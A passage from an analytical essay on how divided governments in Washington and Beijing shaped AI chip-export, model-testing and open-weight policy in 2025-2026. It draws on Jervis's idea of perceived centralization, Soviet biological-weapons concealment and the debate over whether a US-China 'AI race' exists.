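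On 16 November the White House ordered Commerce to close the loophole. Within hours Trump, who was about to leave for Asia, told reporters that he understood "both sides" and had not yet decided, and that acting might cause "a blow-up with China", according to the Washington Post report *Nvidia turmoil exposes growing rift inside Trump's White House* (Waldvogel, Cook and Lerman, 2026). After the trip Bessent said that "the proper chip restrictions are in place" and that remote access "has been curtailed", according to PBS News' *Bessent says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026). A few days later Trump helped Huang, who had lost his job in the scandal over the chips, to become Nvidia's chief executive again. This surprised the administration's China hawks, according to Raw Story's *Cracks emerge in Trump's Cabinet as Nvidia CEO's return blindsides China hawks*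 (2026).

### Who should test new models?

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small unit of the Commerce Department, has more experience testing the most capable AI models than any other part of the US government, but it has no power to stop a release. During 2026, national security officials, including those at the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Office of the National Cyber Director, fought with CAISI over their push for a larger role in testing.

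In April, Collin Burns, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, became head of CAISI. He started on a Monday, and the White House pushed him out that Thursday because he had worked at Anthropic, according to unnamed Washington Post sources quoted in Slashdot's *White House Pushed Out New AI Official After Just Four Days* (2026). A Commerce Department official told The Daily Signal that the department had decided to "move in a different direction" while Burns was still joining, and had picked Chris Fall, a former Energy Department official. The accounts differ on whether the White House overruled the Commerce Department or the department reversed its own decision.

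The next dispute was about an executive order that would let the government examine powerful models before their release. Raw Story's *West Wing hit by 3-way schism*, which summarises a Politico report, describes three camps:

- David Sacks, formerly Trump's AI adviser, wanted as little regulation as possible, so that American companies could outpace Chinese ones.
- Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, wanted stronger barriers around models such as Anthropic's Mythos, in case China got hold of them.
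- Bessent and Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, wanted little regulation but thought companies should volunteer an early look at their models.

The White House invited company leaders to a 21 May signing ceremony for Trump's AI executive order, then cancelled it about three hours beforehand, when some were already flying in, according to Lawfare. Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) reported that Sacks, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Elon Musk had all spoken to Trump since the previous evening. Trump said he disliked parts of the order and didn't want to endanger the American lead over China.

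Their victory was short-lived, as Wiles, Bessent and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, worked to revive the order, and Trump signed it on 2 June. WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order* found few substantive changes to the text, except that the government would get models 30 days before release instead of 90. The scheme is voluntary and gives national-security agencies the lead in drawing up a classified test of hacking ability, with CAISI supporting them. Soon afterwards, administration officials told CAISI to pause its public reports on models, according to a Wall Street Journal story cited in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

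On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed an order that relied on voluntary co-operation, Commerce Secretary Lutnick, on Trump's instructions, sent Anthropic a letter that put its newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, under mandatory export controls. Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, had found a way past the models' safeguards, and its chief executive had phoned Bessent. Dario Amodei told Lutnick by phone that the controls would in effect force Anthropic to take the models offline, and Lutnick replied that this was the goal, according to Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026).

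In *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), lawyers at the firm Mayer Brown call the legal theory behind the letter novel, explaining that the department had never before treated an AI model as a controlled technology or access to a model as an export. Lutnick used his existing authority in this new way while his colleagues were still arguing over who should get new authority.

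Anthropic sent engineers to Washington, where CAISI and the NSA rejected its first fixes. The models returned on 1 July, after the heads of several agencies approved the changes. In Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), officials complain that Anthropic did not honour the June order, while Anthropic says that the government explicitly approved the release of Fable. Both sides could be sincere if one office approved the release and another objected later. A company that has the government's permission needs to know which part of the government gave it and whether the other parts agree.

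Fall resigned from CAISI in July. In October Reuters' *Trump administration plans to move AI testing agency officials to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three of the agency's senior staff would move to the White House. By November it had a new name (the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence), no permanent head and a budget of $10 million, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Two former officials told the Associated Press that its staff now reported informally to a White House office, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Critics fear that politicians will alter or bury its findings, while others think being closer to the president may bring it money and influence.

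### Chinese models that anyone can download

Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, because its weights (the numbers it learned in training) are public. Chinese companies make many of the best ones. In July 2026 China's Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which rivalled leading American models on some tasks, and officials in Washington discussed whether to restrict Chinese models. They also accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable, which means training a model on Fable's outputs.

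A senior White House official told Hugo Lowell of WIRED, "It's not an argument with two sides, it's an argument with ten sides." Lowell described where the main participants stood.

| Official | What he or she favoured in July 2026 | Main source of influence |
|---|---|---|
| Howard Lutnick, commerce secretary | Encouraging American companies to release open-weight models; he played down Kimi K3 | Export controls and trade blacklists |
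| Scott Bessent, treasury secretary | Punishing distillation, and faster work on Western open-weight models | Sanctions and trade talks with China |
| Sean Cairncross, national cyber director | A hard line on Chinese companies, above all on distillation | A White House mandate to write policy on security risks |
| David Sacks, outside adviser | Leaving open-weight models alone | A direct line to Trump and 1.6 million followers on X |
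| Susie Wiles, chief of staff | Lowell doesn't give her a position | Deciding which proposals reached the president |

Wiles, Bessent and Lutnick considered sanctions, a trade blacklist, and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with the Chinese developers. After an outcry from Silicon Valley, they backed off and turned to making American models more competitive, according to a New York Times report summarised in The Decoder's *Silicon Valley's rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*. In August the White House finished its framework for reviewing new models. The framework expressly exempts open-weight models after their release, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China*.

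A ban would also have been hard to enforce. In Open Source For You's *Open-Weight AI Leaves Washington Facing A Ban It Cannot Enforce*, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution points out that the weights are freely available online and that a ban might violate the constitutional right to free speech. A single rational actor might well have dropped the idea for those reasons alone.

### Agencies, access, lobbying or one man's mind?

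One explanation is that each department pursued its own interests. Commerce promotes American business, so it should favour sales and resist bans. Some evidence for this predates Trump's second term. *Inside the Biden Administration's Gamble to Freeze China's AI Future* describes a similar split under Joe Biden, when the White House wanted to restrict more kinds of chip-making equipment than Commerce did. Biden's commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, called trying to hold China back "a fool's errand". Commerce was thus relatively cautious about restrictions under two administrations with very different politics.

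The record on Chinese models fits this pattern less well. In 2025 Commerce considered putting several Chinese AI companies on the Entity List, which would have barred American customers from accessing their models without a licence. It also drafted rules aimed at Chinese open-weight models, according to Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI*. Officials who worried about stifling innovation stopped both measures. In July 2026, however, people familiar with the discussions said Commerce found such restrictions unworkable, while parts of the White House pressed for them.

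This seems to show that forecasters cannot assume an agency has a fixed position. But Commerce's position may have changed less than the two reports suggest, since a department can consider a measure without favouring it. The department also contains an export-control bureau, a testing centre and officials who promote trade, so the staff who drafted the rules in 2025 may not be the ones who called them unworkable a year later. Circumstances had also changed. By July 2026, Chinese models handled about 45 per cent of the business traffic on OpenRouter, a service that connects customers to many models.

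Individual officials also changed their positions. In late 2025 Bessent suggested that the US might sell China Nvidia's most advanced chips after a delay, the Washington Examiner reported in *China hawks urge caution as Bessent floats sales of top Nvidia chips*. A year later he was attacking Commerce for being too soft on chip exports, and within days he said that no more restrictions were needed. He may have reached that last view because Commerce had closed the loophole, or because Trump wanted good relations with China. He held the same post throughout, so nobody could have predicted his views from his job title.

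Departments were much more consistent about wanting control. Cairncross thought the Treasury had become too involved in AI, while Bessent's allies thought Cairncross was too slow, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center*. Lutnick relied on export controls in all three disputes, by using, delaying or declining to extend them. So knowing an agency's interests may be more useful for predicting whether it will fight to control a decision than for predicting what it will decide.

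Personal access to Trump explains some of the timing. Huang met Trump just before the H20 licences, and Sacks, Zuckerberg and Musk called him just before he cancelled the signing. But Trump signed a similar order twelve days later, so the callers gained only that delay and a shorter review period. Access is most useful to the last person who speaks to the president, so later conversations can reduce its effect.

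Company lobbying has a similar weakness as an explanation, because companies were often on opposite sides. OpenAI and Anthropic pressed for restrictions on Chinese models, while Nvidia, Microsoft, Google and Meta organised against the restrictions. Christopher Padilla, a former Commerce official, called the dispute a "cage fight over the future of the AI industry". If lobbying decided the matter, we would still need to explain why one group of rich companies beat another. Nvidia's record is also mixed, since its lobbying did not prevent the restriction of April 2025.

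The last explanation is that Trump kept changing his mind. It fits the chip reversals, the cancelled ceremony and Trump's own claim to understand both sides. It is also the closest to Krasner's view that presidents matter more than their officials. Lutnick's behaviour only partly supports that view. In June he acted within a day of Amazon's warning because Trump told him to. But in the autumn, if Caputo and Curi's sources are right, he put off curbs that Trump had approved three times. The department had shown in June that it could move quickly, so slow routines had little to do with the delay. Lutnick most likely guessed that Trump did not feel strongly about the curbs, and Trump's remarks on 16 November suggest he was right.

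A forecaster who ignored all these people and watched the diplomatic calendar might still have done fairly well. Industry officials expected no tough measures on Chinese models before Xi Jinping visited Washington in September, and Trump softened the chip order as he left for Asia. A single actor who wanted calm before each summit would have behaved much the same. This model doesn't explain the order against Anthropic, which involved no Chinese counterpart to placate, or why Trump stopped the May ceremony and then signed in June. But it may still be the best simple guide to whether new restrictions will arrive before a summit, which is the question that matters most to Beijing.

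### Can we trust the accounts?

Much of this history comes from officials who spoke anonymously, often about their rivals. An aide who says that Lutnick "stalled" may be describing disobedience, or may have lost an ordinary disagreement about drafting. Reporters also have more reason to write about a quarrel than about a meeting where everyone agreed, so the published record probably makes the administration look more divided than it was.

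Sources sometimes contradict one another on simple facts. Axios reported that Bessent was the first official to hear Amazon's warning about Anthropic, and that he stood beside Trump at the G7 summit during the dispute. A few weeks later, Lowell reported that Bessent had played "virtually no role" in restricting the company. Perhaps he passed on the warning and left the rest to Lutnick, but the two reports give very different impressions of his importance.

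There is also less evidence than the number of articles suggests, because several news sites simply repeated the Washington Post's account of the split over Nvidia. Public statements by Trump, Bessent and Lutnick, and the text of the orders they signed, are stronger evidence. They establish that the reversals happened and that Bessent publicly criticised Commerce. Only the anonymous sources support the claim that Lutnick defied the president.

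### Fragmented authoritarianism

Chinese officials rarely describe their quarrels to reporters, so divisions within the government are easy to miss. In *Policy Making in China* (1988), a study of how the government made decisions about energy, Kenneth Lieberthal and Michel Oksenberg found that authority below the very top was split among ministries and provinces. Their account became known as fragmented authoritarianism.

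A Chinese ministry and a province have the same bureaucratic rank, so neither can give the other a binding order. If they disagree, they must bargain until they reach a consensus, or persuade a leader who outranks both to decide. Top leaders have little time, so many disputes drag on, and an agency that can't get its way can often delay a decision. The Three Gorges Dam is the classic example. Areas upstream would lose land and have to resettle people, areas downstream would gain protection from floods, and the ministries concerned with power, water and shipping had different priorities. Leaders had been discussing a dam since the 1950s, but China's legislature didn't approve it until 1992.

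Lieberthal and Oksenberg wrote about economic policy in the 1980s. Since 2012, Xi has concentrated power in Communist Party commissions led by him or his close colleagues, so he can settle more disputes than his predecessors could. But he has also kept authority over AI divided. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, an analysis of the coming AI talks between the two countries, describes the Chinese system as "fragmented by design". Since the party congress of 2022, Xi has balanced the responsibilities of senior leaders and has not put any one of them in charge of AI.

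| Body | Authority over AI | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) | Clears AI services for public use; regulates algorithms, data and online content | A remit over industry or military use |
| Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) | Industrial policy and technical standards | Authority over national security |
| National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) | Planning, investment and data centres | In-house technical expertise on model safety |
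| Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST) | Research funding | Power over what companies release |
| Ministry of Foreign Affairs | Represents China in talks about AI | The rank, budget and expertise to direct the others |
| Ministries of Public Security and State Security | Cybercrime, infrastructure and intelligence | Close links with the institutes that test models |
| People's Liberation Army (PLA) | Military use, through its own chain of command | A civilian role |

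In China, the people best able to test a model mostly work in institutes such as the Shanghai AI Laboratory. The China AI Safety and Development Association, the country's counterpart to CAISI, is a network of these institutes. It doesn't test models itself, although some of its members do.

The arrangement also affects what Xi hears. Cai Qi, his chief of staff, has a senior role in the party body above the CAC, so warnings about AI from the censors and security services probably reach Xi quickly. Ding Xuexiang, a vice premier, oversees science and economic planning. If Schub's findings about American advisers carry over to China, Cai and Ding will notice different things about the same model. Cai's officials might focus on the answers it could give users about the party, while Ding's might focus on how factories could use it.

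### Provinces and companies

Chinese provinces compete with one another, as ministries do. Local officials win promotion partly by producing growth, so a governor has reason to build a data centre even if the neighbouring province already has too many. Xi complained about this in July 2025, when he asked whether every province needed to develop AI, computing power and electric cars. The central government had made these industries a priority, but provincial officials pursued them more eagerly than he wanted. The number of data centres in China, which some foreigners use to measure "China's" commitment to AI, therefore partly reflects the ambitions of local officials.

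Local governments also make rules. Shenzhen and Shanghai both passed regulations to promote AI in 2022, although China had no general AI law. The political scientist Sebastian Heilmann has described this as a regular method of Chinese government, in which local officials try out policies and the central government decides which ones to spread. This lets the central government test an idea on a small scale, but an outsider may mistake a city's trial for national policy.

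The US is divided in a similar way, and its states have passed most of the laws on AI. Wu argues in *Techno-Federalism* that the two countries have become more alike in this respect, and that technology companies have become a third regulator alongside central and local governments. These companies can play one jurisdiction off against another, and officials depend on them for expertise and investment. Wu objects to accounts that treat the AI race purely as a confrontation between two states with opposite values, because they leave out most of the people who write the rules.

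Wu's argument is convincing for matters such as privacy or the use of AI in courts, where local rules matter. It explains less about chip exports or the order against Anthropic, because no American state had a say in either and the companies acted as lobbyists and informants rather than regulators.

### Who in China buys Nvidia chips?

In the summer of 2025, just as the US government agreed to let Nvidia sell its H20 chip to China again, Chinese regulators began to discourage companies from buying it. At the end of July, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the chip. The Financial Times reported that the CAC, the National Development and Reform Commission and the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology had acted partly because Chinese leaders were insulted by what Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said in a television interview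 about Chinese dependence on American technology. If so, the regulators treated one cabinet member's comments as US policy.

Tom's Hardware's *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models* notes that Beijing has continued to urge companies to use Chinese technology. Meanwhile, procurement documents studied by the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington think tank that favours a hard line on China, show that China's army kept buying American chips from Nvidia, even as it used a growing share of Huawei processors. FDD (2026) attributes the Nvidia purchases to a lack of Chinese alternatives for the most demanding work.

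From outside, the army's purchases could be either coordinated policy or a case of one part of the state ignoring another. A government that wanted to build up its own chip industry might sensibly make commercial companies buy Chinese chips while letting the army have the best ones available. The purchases would be better evidence of division if the regulators' guidance had covered the army, or if anyone in Beijing had tried to stop them.

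Chinese officials may be starting another dispute, over whether to keep foreigners from using the country's most advanced models. Sam Bresnick, a researcher at Georgetown University, saw early signs of this debate in August 2026, though he called it "scuttlebutt" (Gioino, 2026, *Trump meets AI giants, Senate Dems decry 'unpredictable' governance*). Officials who want the world to depend on Chinese AI would presumably oppose such a limit, and those who worry about security would support it. American officials have had the same argument about chips.

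### The expertise-authority gap

Asia Society's analysis describes an "expertise-authority gap" in both governments: the people who know how to test advanced models are usually not the people with the power to make decisions. In the US, CAISI has the expertise, while cabinet members and security agencies have the authority. In China, the institutes have the expertise, and authority is divided among the CAC, the planners, the security services and the army.

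This gap matters more when an agreement depends on testing AI models. Two presidents can promise to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons without any such tests. But to carry out a promise not to release models that could help somebody make a biological weapon, officials would have to agree on how to measure that ability, what score is too high, who runs the test, and who can stop a release if a model fails. The promise has little content if the negotiators can't answer these questions or commit the people who can.

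The history of US-China talks on AI fits fairly well with the view that divisions inside each government shape policy. The first official dialogue was held in Geneva in May 2024. Staff from the National Security Council and the State Department led the American side, and the Chinese foreign ministry sent its department for North America. Neither delegation's leaders had expertise in testing models or authority over their release. That November, Biden and Xi agreed in Lima that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. The Geneva channel ended when the American administration changed.

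Trump and Xi revived the idea of a US-China dialogue on AI at their Beijing summit in May 2026. China announced a new dialogue as a formal result of the meeting, but Washington issued no matching statement until after Xi's visit in September, when it announced a dialogue and a channel for AI incidents. Treasury Secretary Bessent has a leading role on the American side because the dialogue grew out of the trade negotiations he runs. He has access to Trump and authority to bargain, but the Treasury has few staff for this work and little experience with AI.

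Mistrust could explain the slow progress just as well as internal divisions. Each country suspects that the other would use safety talks to learn its secrets or slow it down, so even two perfectly organised governments might refuse to share test results. Asia Society's analysis accepts that mistrust is fundamental, and argues only that fragmentation can defeat an agreement even when leaders want one. The dispute with Anthropic gives some reason to doubt that fragmentation in the US government is permanent. Once Trump cared about the result, CAISI, the NSA and several departments assessed a set of technical fixes within three weeks. But they improvised, and they were working with an American company that had strong reasons to co-operate.

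That kind of improvisation also depends on particular people. For eight months, Wiles steered proposals from government departments through the White House. She is no longer chief of staff, and The Information's *White House Moves to Fill 'Void' on AI and Cyber Policy* describes an effort to replace the coordination she provided. A Chinese negotiator who had learned that Wiles usually had the last word would now have to find out who does.

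Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November 2026, and the two sides described the result differently. Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. According to China's account, reported by Catherine Thorbecke in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America found no such agreement in any written statement released after the talks.

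These accounts could all be honest descriptions of one conversation, but they would bind different people. Bessent's version would mostly concern the Pentagon and the PLA, neither of which he controls. The Chinese version would also cover civilian AI, so it would involve the CAC, MIIT and every company that builds a model. Trump's version sets no requirements yet. Without a shared text, officials in each country can follow whichever version suits their department.

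Asia Society's analysis suggests starting with a narrow subject, such as keeping AI from helping terrorists build nuclear or biological weapons. Neither government wants that. China's official AI safety guidelines already list the danger, and the US Energy Department has run classified tests of Anthropic's models for nuclear risks since 2024. Each side's choice of delegates will show how seriously it takes the work. If China sends Zeng Yi, who runs an AI safety institute in Beijing, and the US sends people from CAISI or the Energy Department along with Bessent, the two sides could at least discuss how to run a test. A meeting of diplomats and trade negotiators would be much more like the Geneva meeting.

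## Why do observers see rivals as more unified than they are?

Officials know from daily experience that their own government is divided, but easily forget that a rival's may be too. The political scientist Robert Jervis examined this error in *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), under the heading "perceptions of centralization". People commonly see another state's behaviour as "more centralized, planned, and coordinated than it is". They mistake accidents, routines and local officers' initiatives for parts of a plan.

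### A quarrel over Samoa

Jervis first points out that officials see more of how their own government makes decisions than of how a foreign one does. In their own government, they hear the arguments and know when a memo goes missing. But they mostly see only the results of a foreign government's decisions, and it is easier to think of a purpose that would explain a result than to reconstruct an argument they never heard. People also like simple explanations, so if four awkward things happen in a week, it is more appealing to blame one hostile plan than four unrelated causes.

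Observers also tend to assume that their own side is following orders. Jervis's 1968 article *Hypotheses on Misperception* describes a dispute between Germany and the United States over Samoa in the late 1880s. Both governments were trying to settle it, but their agents in the islands kept behaving provocatively. Each government assumed that its own agents were obeying instructions and that the other side's agents were carrying out official policy, so each thought its friendliness had been met with hostility. In January 1889 the German consul even declared martial law, which Bismarck soon disowned.

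Jervis gives another example from the 1950s, when American U-2 planes secretly flew over the Soviet Union. Americans who knew about the flights could make better sense of some Soviet complaints, but Jervis points out that the knowledge could also mislead them. Information known to one Soviet office did not necessarily reach the others, so these Americans might read a Soviet message as a reaction to the flights when the official who wrote it had never heard of them.

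He also warned that states learn about each other largely through foreign ministries, and so mistake the ministry's position for the government's. In 1918 Allied ambassadors in Tokyo talked mostly to the foreign minister, Motono Ichiro, who wanted to send troops to Siberia without waiting for American consent. They wrongly concluded that Japan was about to do so, although most of Motono's colleagues disagreed with him.

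Rivalry makes observers overestimate unity even more. Jervis thought that hostile blocs overestimate each other's unity, and that outsiders overestimate an alliance's unity more than its members do. When China and the Soviet Union fell out around 1960, James Angleton, the CIA's head of counterintelligence, believed that the two were staging the quarrel to deceive the West.

Jervis's evidence consists of cases where we now know that the observer was wrong, so we can't use it to estimate how often observers make the opposite mistake and see a rival as more divided than it is. Some British officials made that mistake in the 1930s, when they hoped to strengthen the "moderates" around Hitler, who turned out to have very little influence over him. A government that blames every hostile act on a faction or a reckless official will sometimes miss a real plan.

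### Do people see minds in groups?

Psychologists have tested the more basic question of whether people treat a group as having a mind at all. In 1944 Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel found that people who watched simple shapes move around a screen described them as chasing or hiding from one another. Paul Bloom and Csaba Veres repeated the experiment in 1999 with small groups of shapes in place of single ones. When the groups moved in a structured way, viewers attributed purposes to them as readily as to single shapes.

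In 2012, Adam Waytz and Liane Young tested whether people see less of a mind in a group's members when they see more of one in the group itself. They had 24 people rate 20 groups, including McDonald's, the US Marine Corps and all Facebook users, on how far the group had a mind of its own and how far its average member did. The more of a mind people saw in a group, the less they tended to see in its members (a correlation of −0.60). They also tended to see more of a mind in groups that seemed more cohesive (0.87). A second study, with 18 people and 20 other groups, had similar results, and its participants also held groups more responsible for their actions when they saw more of a mind in them.

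Those correlations don't show that cohesion causes the effect, so Waytz and Young then varied cohesion directly. They described student clubs to 62 people, some as close-knit, with members who came from the same town and shared a house, and others as scattered. On a seven-point scale for having a mind, people rated the close-knit clubs higher than the scattered ones (4.5 against 3.2) and their members slightly lower (5.4 against 6.1). Finally, 25 people watched videos of fish. They rated the average fish 5.2 for having a mind if it swam in a disorderly group, but 2.5 if it swam in a neat shoal.

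People also sometimes attribute a belief or preference to a group without attributing it to the members, so they aren't just using the group's name as shorthand. In *The Neural Bases of Directed and Spontaneous Mental State Attributions*, Jenkins, Dodell-Feder and colleagues (2014) gave 116 students and staff at Yale short stories about groups. In one, some members of a community association want punk at an event and can't stand classical music, others want the reverse, and the association settles on classic rock. Participants tended to agree that the groups in such stories had a preference or belief that they did not ascribe to the members. The researchers also scanned the brains of 19 people who read sentences about a man called George Hailwood or a company called United Food Corp. Regions that people use to think about other minds were more active than for sentences about things, with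 no significant difference between the man and the company. However, a study of 19 people could easily miss a small difference, and the researchers accept that participants may have pictured the company's employees.

This seems relevant to foreign affairs. A foreign government whose officials all repeat the same phrases looks much like the close-knit club, and an observer who sees it as one mind may pay less attention to the people inside. But none of these experiments shows that people overrate a group's unity, because none compares their answers with how united the group was. The participants who said that the association preferred classic rock may well have been right, since on List and Pettit's account a group can hold a view that none of its members holds. The participants also had no rival to fear and no staff of analysts to correct them.

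A 1980 experiment by George Quattrone and Edward Jones comes closer to rivalry. Students at Princeton and Rutgers saw one student make a choice, and were more willing to conclude that other students at that student's university would choose the same way if it was the rival university rather than their own. Testing Jervis's claim would require a similar experiment in which officials judged whether an incident was a blunder or a plan, with the same incident attributed to their own country, an ally or a rival.

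### A ban and a secret programme

Jervis's point about foreign ministries matters a lot when a state signs a treaty. In 1972 the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans the development, production and stockpiling of germ weapons. At about the same time its leaders approved a large new programme to develop them, and Biopreparat soon ran much of the work under cover of civilian research. The convention did not provide for inspections, because American and Soviet negotiators had dropped the verification measures in an earlier British draft.

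Alibek writes in *Biohazard*, a memoir of his years as Biopreparat's deputy chief, that nearly every important government institution played a part in the Soviet germ weapons program, including the ministries of agriculture and health and the party's Central Committee. By his account, the army was not simply cheating behind the diplomats' backs. Secrecy divided people by clearance more than by ministry. Vector, a virus institute in Siberia, had about 4,200 employees, of whom about 30 were cleared to know that the work was for attack. The others were told that they were doing civilian research or protecting the country against foreign germ weapons.

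It is less clear how much the diplomats knew in 1972. Arkady Shevchenko, a Soviet diplomat who later defected, wrote that the foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, wanted the convention for propaganda, and that the generals went along because without inspections nobody would find out. If so, Gromyko did not act in good faith. But this is one man's recollection, and it doesn't show what the negotiators in Geneva had heard.

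The evidence for 1990 is much better. Hoffman (2010), in *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990*, published internal papers kept by Vitaly Katayev, a Central Committee official. By 1990, a leading Soviet scientist had defected to Britain and described the programme. Western governments were also still asking about a 1979 anthrax outbreak near a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk, which Soviet officials had blamed on tainted meat.

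On 5 January 1990 the Foreign Ministry sent 15 people a draft resolution that proposed telling the West the outbreak was under investigation and exchanging some information with the Americans. Five days later the defence minister, Dmitri Yazov, objected that this would contradict everything the Soviet Union had said about never having had such weapons. The next day Viktor Karpov, a deputy foreign minister, withdrew the passage as "unfortunate ambiguous wording". Two Central Committee staff members complained that he should never have circulated it.

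So at least one senior diplomat knew that there was something to hide. Alibek recalls that when he brought Karpov the official denial later that year, Karpov said he knew none of it was true. According to Hoffman, the foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, also knew about the concealment. On 15 May Lev Zaikov, who oversaw the arms industry, sent Shevardnadze and Mikhail Gorbachev a letter about the programme that left a good deal out, so even the president was getting a doctored account. Two days later the American secretary of state, James Baker, raised the programme with Shevardnadze in Shevardnadze's car. Shevardnadze replied that he didn't think it could be so but would check. In July officials met in Zaikov's office to write a fuller answer. Shevardnadze (1990), in *Comrade Shevardnadze’s response to J. Baker’s memo*, was to tell Baker, "We have no biological weapons."

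American negotiators could therefore learn very little from how honest a Soviet diplomat seemed. A denial is evidence against a weapons programme only if the diplomat would be less likely to make it when the programme exists. Soviet diplomats would have denied the programme either way, sincerely if they didn't know about it and under orders if they did.

The violation also didn't reflect what every part of the Soviet state wanted. Some people in the Foreign Ministry would have preferred a little more openness, and an American who assumed that everyone in Moscow was equally keen to deceive would have missed them. But noticing them might not have improved a forecast, since they gave in within six days.

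Western governments may even have overestimated Soviet divisions. They raised the matter privately, partly to avoid weakening Gorbachev. In the 1990s, American reports suggested that Boris Yeltsin wanted to end the programme but that his officials were obstructing him. Yeltsin promised to dismiss several of the men who had run it, then left most of them in place. It can be hard to tell from abroad whether a leader can't control his generals or doesn't much want to.

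The American government was not fully coordinated either. In the 1960s the FBI and the Army used double agents to feed Soviet intelligence false documents about American chemical and germ weapons. After President Nixon gave up germ weapons in 1969, some of this material suggested that the US was secretly keeping a programme. The National Security Council apparently heard about the operation only in 1971, when the convention was nearly ready. No known Soviet document shows that the false material influenced the Soviet decision to cheat. But a Soviet analyst who believed it would naturally have seen Nixon's announcement as part of a coordinated deception.

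### Are the US and China in one AI race?

People use the phrase "AI race" for two different claims. The weaker is that the American and Chinese governments both want their country to lead in AI. The stronger is that both are trying to be first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that can do most mental work at least as well as people), because the winner would gain a decisive and lasting advantage. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies the risks of AI at Cambridge, calls the stronger claim a "dangerous fiction".

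*An AI race for strategic advantage* (Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2018) warned that talk of a race, as well as a real one, might encourage developers to cut corners on safety. ÓhÉigeartaigh has since argued, as quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), that "a race needs at least two competitors trying to win", and that China doesn't appear to be trying to win this one. The stronger versions of the race story come almost entirely from the West. The AGI race that does exist is mainly between companies headquartered in the US.

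Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that the Chinese government's AI+ plan, its fullest statement of AI strategy, is about getting AI into ordinary industries and doesn't mention AGI. The Five-Year Plan of March 2026 mentions AGI only as something to explore. The government also hasn't gathered the country's computing power into one project, as a serious state-led attempt to build AGI would probably require. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba say they want to build AGI, but they have far less money for it than their American rivals. Zhipu had raised about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI.

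American companies, meanwhile, have energetically promoted the race with China. According to Transformer, Sam Altman told US intelligence officials in 2017 that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in public money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. The day after Trump's inauguration in 2025, Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, ran a full-page advertisement in the Washington Post telling him that America must win "the AI War". When OpenAI advised the government on its AI Action Plan, it mentioned China more than 30 times and used it to support every proposal, including looser copyright rules. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website which warned that a Californian safety bill would let China take the lead. Lawfare reports that lobbyists made the same argument for blocking state AI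 laws in general.

This is good evidence that companies found the story useful, but not that they invented it or that it is false. American alarm dates from 2017, when China's State Council set a goal of making the country a world leader in AI by 2030. Transformer accepts that some people who talk about a race sincerely believe in it. The companies also draw opposite conclusions from the story, since Anthropic wants to keep advanced chips out of China and Nvidia wants to sell them there. The critics are not entirely independent of one another. The Transformer article draws on a paper that the article's author wrote with Ó hÉigeartaigh, and the magazine's main funder is one of the foundations the article describes as shaping Biden's policy.

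The best reply to Ó hÉigeartaigh is that leaders have said plainly that they want to win. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) lists some of the evidence. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. The AI Action Plan of 2025 says "it is imperative that the United States and its allies win this race". Niall Ferguson, a historian at Stanford's Hoover Institution, thinks there are two real races, one between companies and one between superpowers, and describes both as "barely controlled" in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* (2026).

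These declarations strongly support the modest claim but support the stronger one less well, because American officials disagree about where the finish line is, or whether there is one. David Sacks, as Trump's AI adviser, said that winning meant getting the world to run on American technology, and his colleague Sriram Krishnan dismissed the idea that AGI was close. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, add that a government bent on racing would be unlikely to keep loosening its controls on chip sales to China. It is an open question whether "the US", let alone China, is in the race that American companies describe.

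A state can be dangerous without having a single will. The Soviet Union built an enormous stock of germ weapons even though some of its ministers were only partly informed about them, and American companies can race each other towards AGI without any national decision to do so. If a Chinese company reached AGI first, its lead could matter a great deal even if nobody in the Chinese government had planned it. In *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, Graylin sensibly accepts that the competition and its risks are real, but argues that the idea that whoever finishes first wins a permanent advantage needs much closer examination.

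The Soviet case also shows the risk of relying on published plans. A government would probably leave a secret AGI project out of its public strategy, so the lack of one in the AI+ plan is weak evidence that none exists. The absence of any effort to pool computing power is better evidence, because the chips and electricity that such a project would use are hard to hide, but it is not conclusive. Biopreparat hid in factories and institutes that did some real civilian work, and a data centre that serves chatbots by day could similarly train a secret model at night.

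The perception of centralization affects Chinese observers too. Rendall and colleagues worry that China may feel compelled to race if it comes to believe the US is racing. The Action Plan came out while Samm Sacks, an American researcher on Chinese technology policy, was at an AI conference in Shanghai. It opens by saying the US is in a race for "global dominance". According to Transformer, a Chinese participant at the conference said this made things very hard for people in China arguing for safety rules.

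## What changes in models of races and bargaining when each side is divided?
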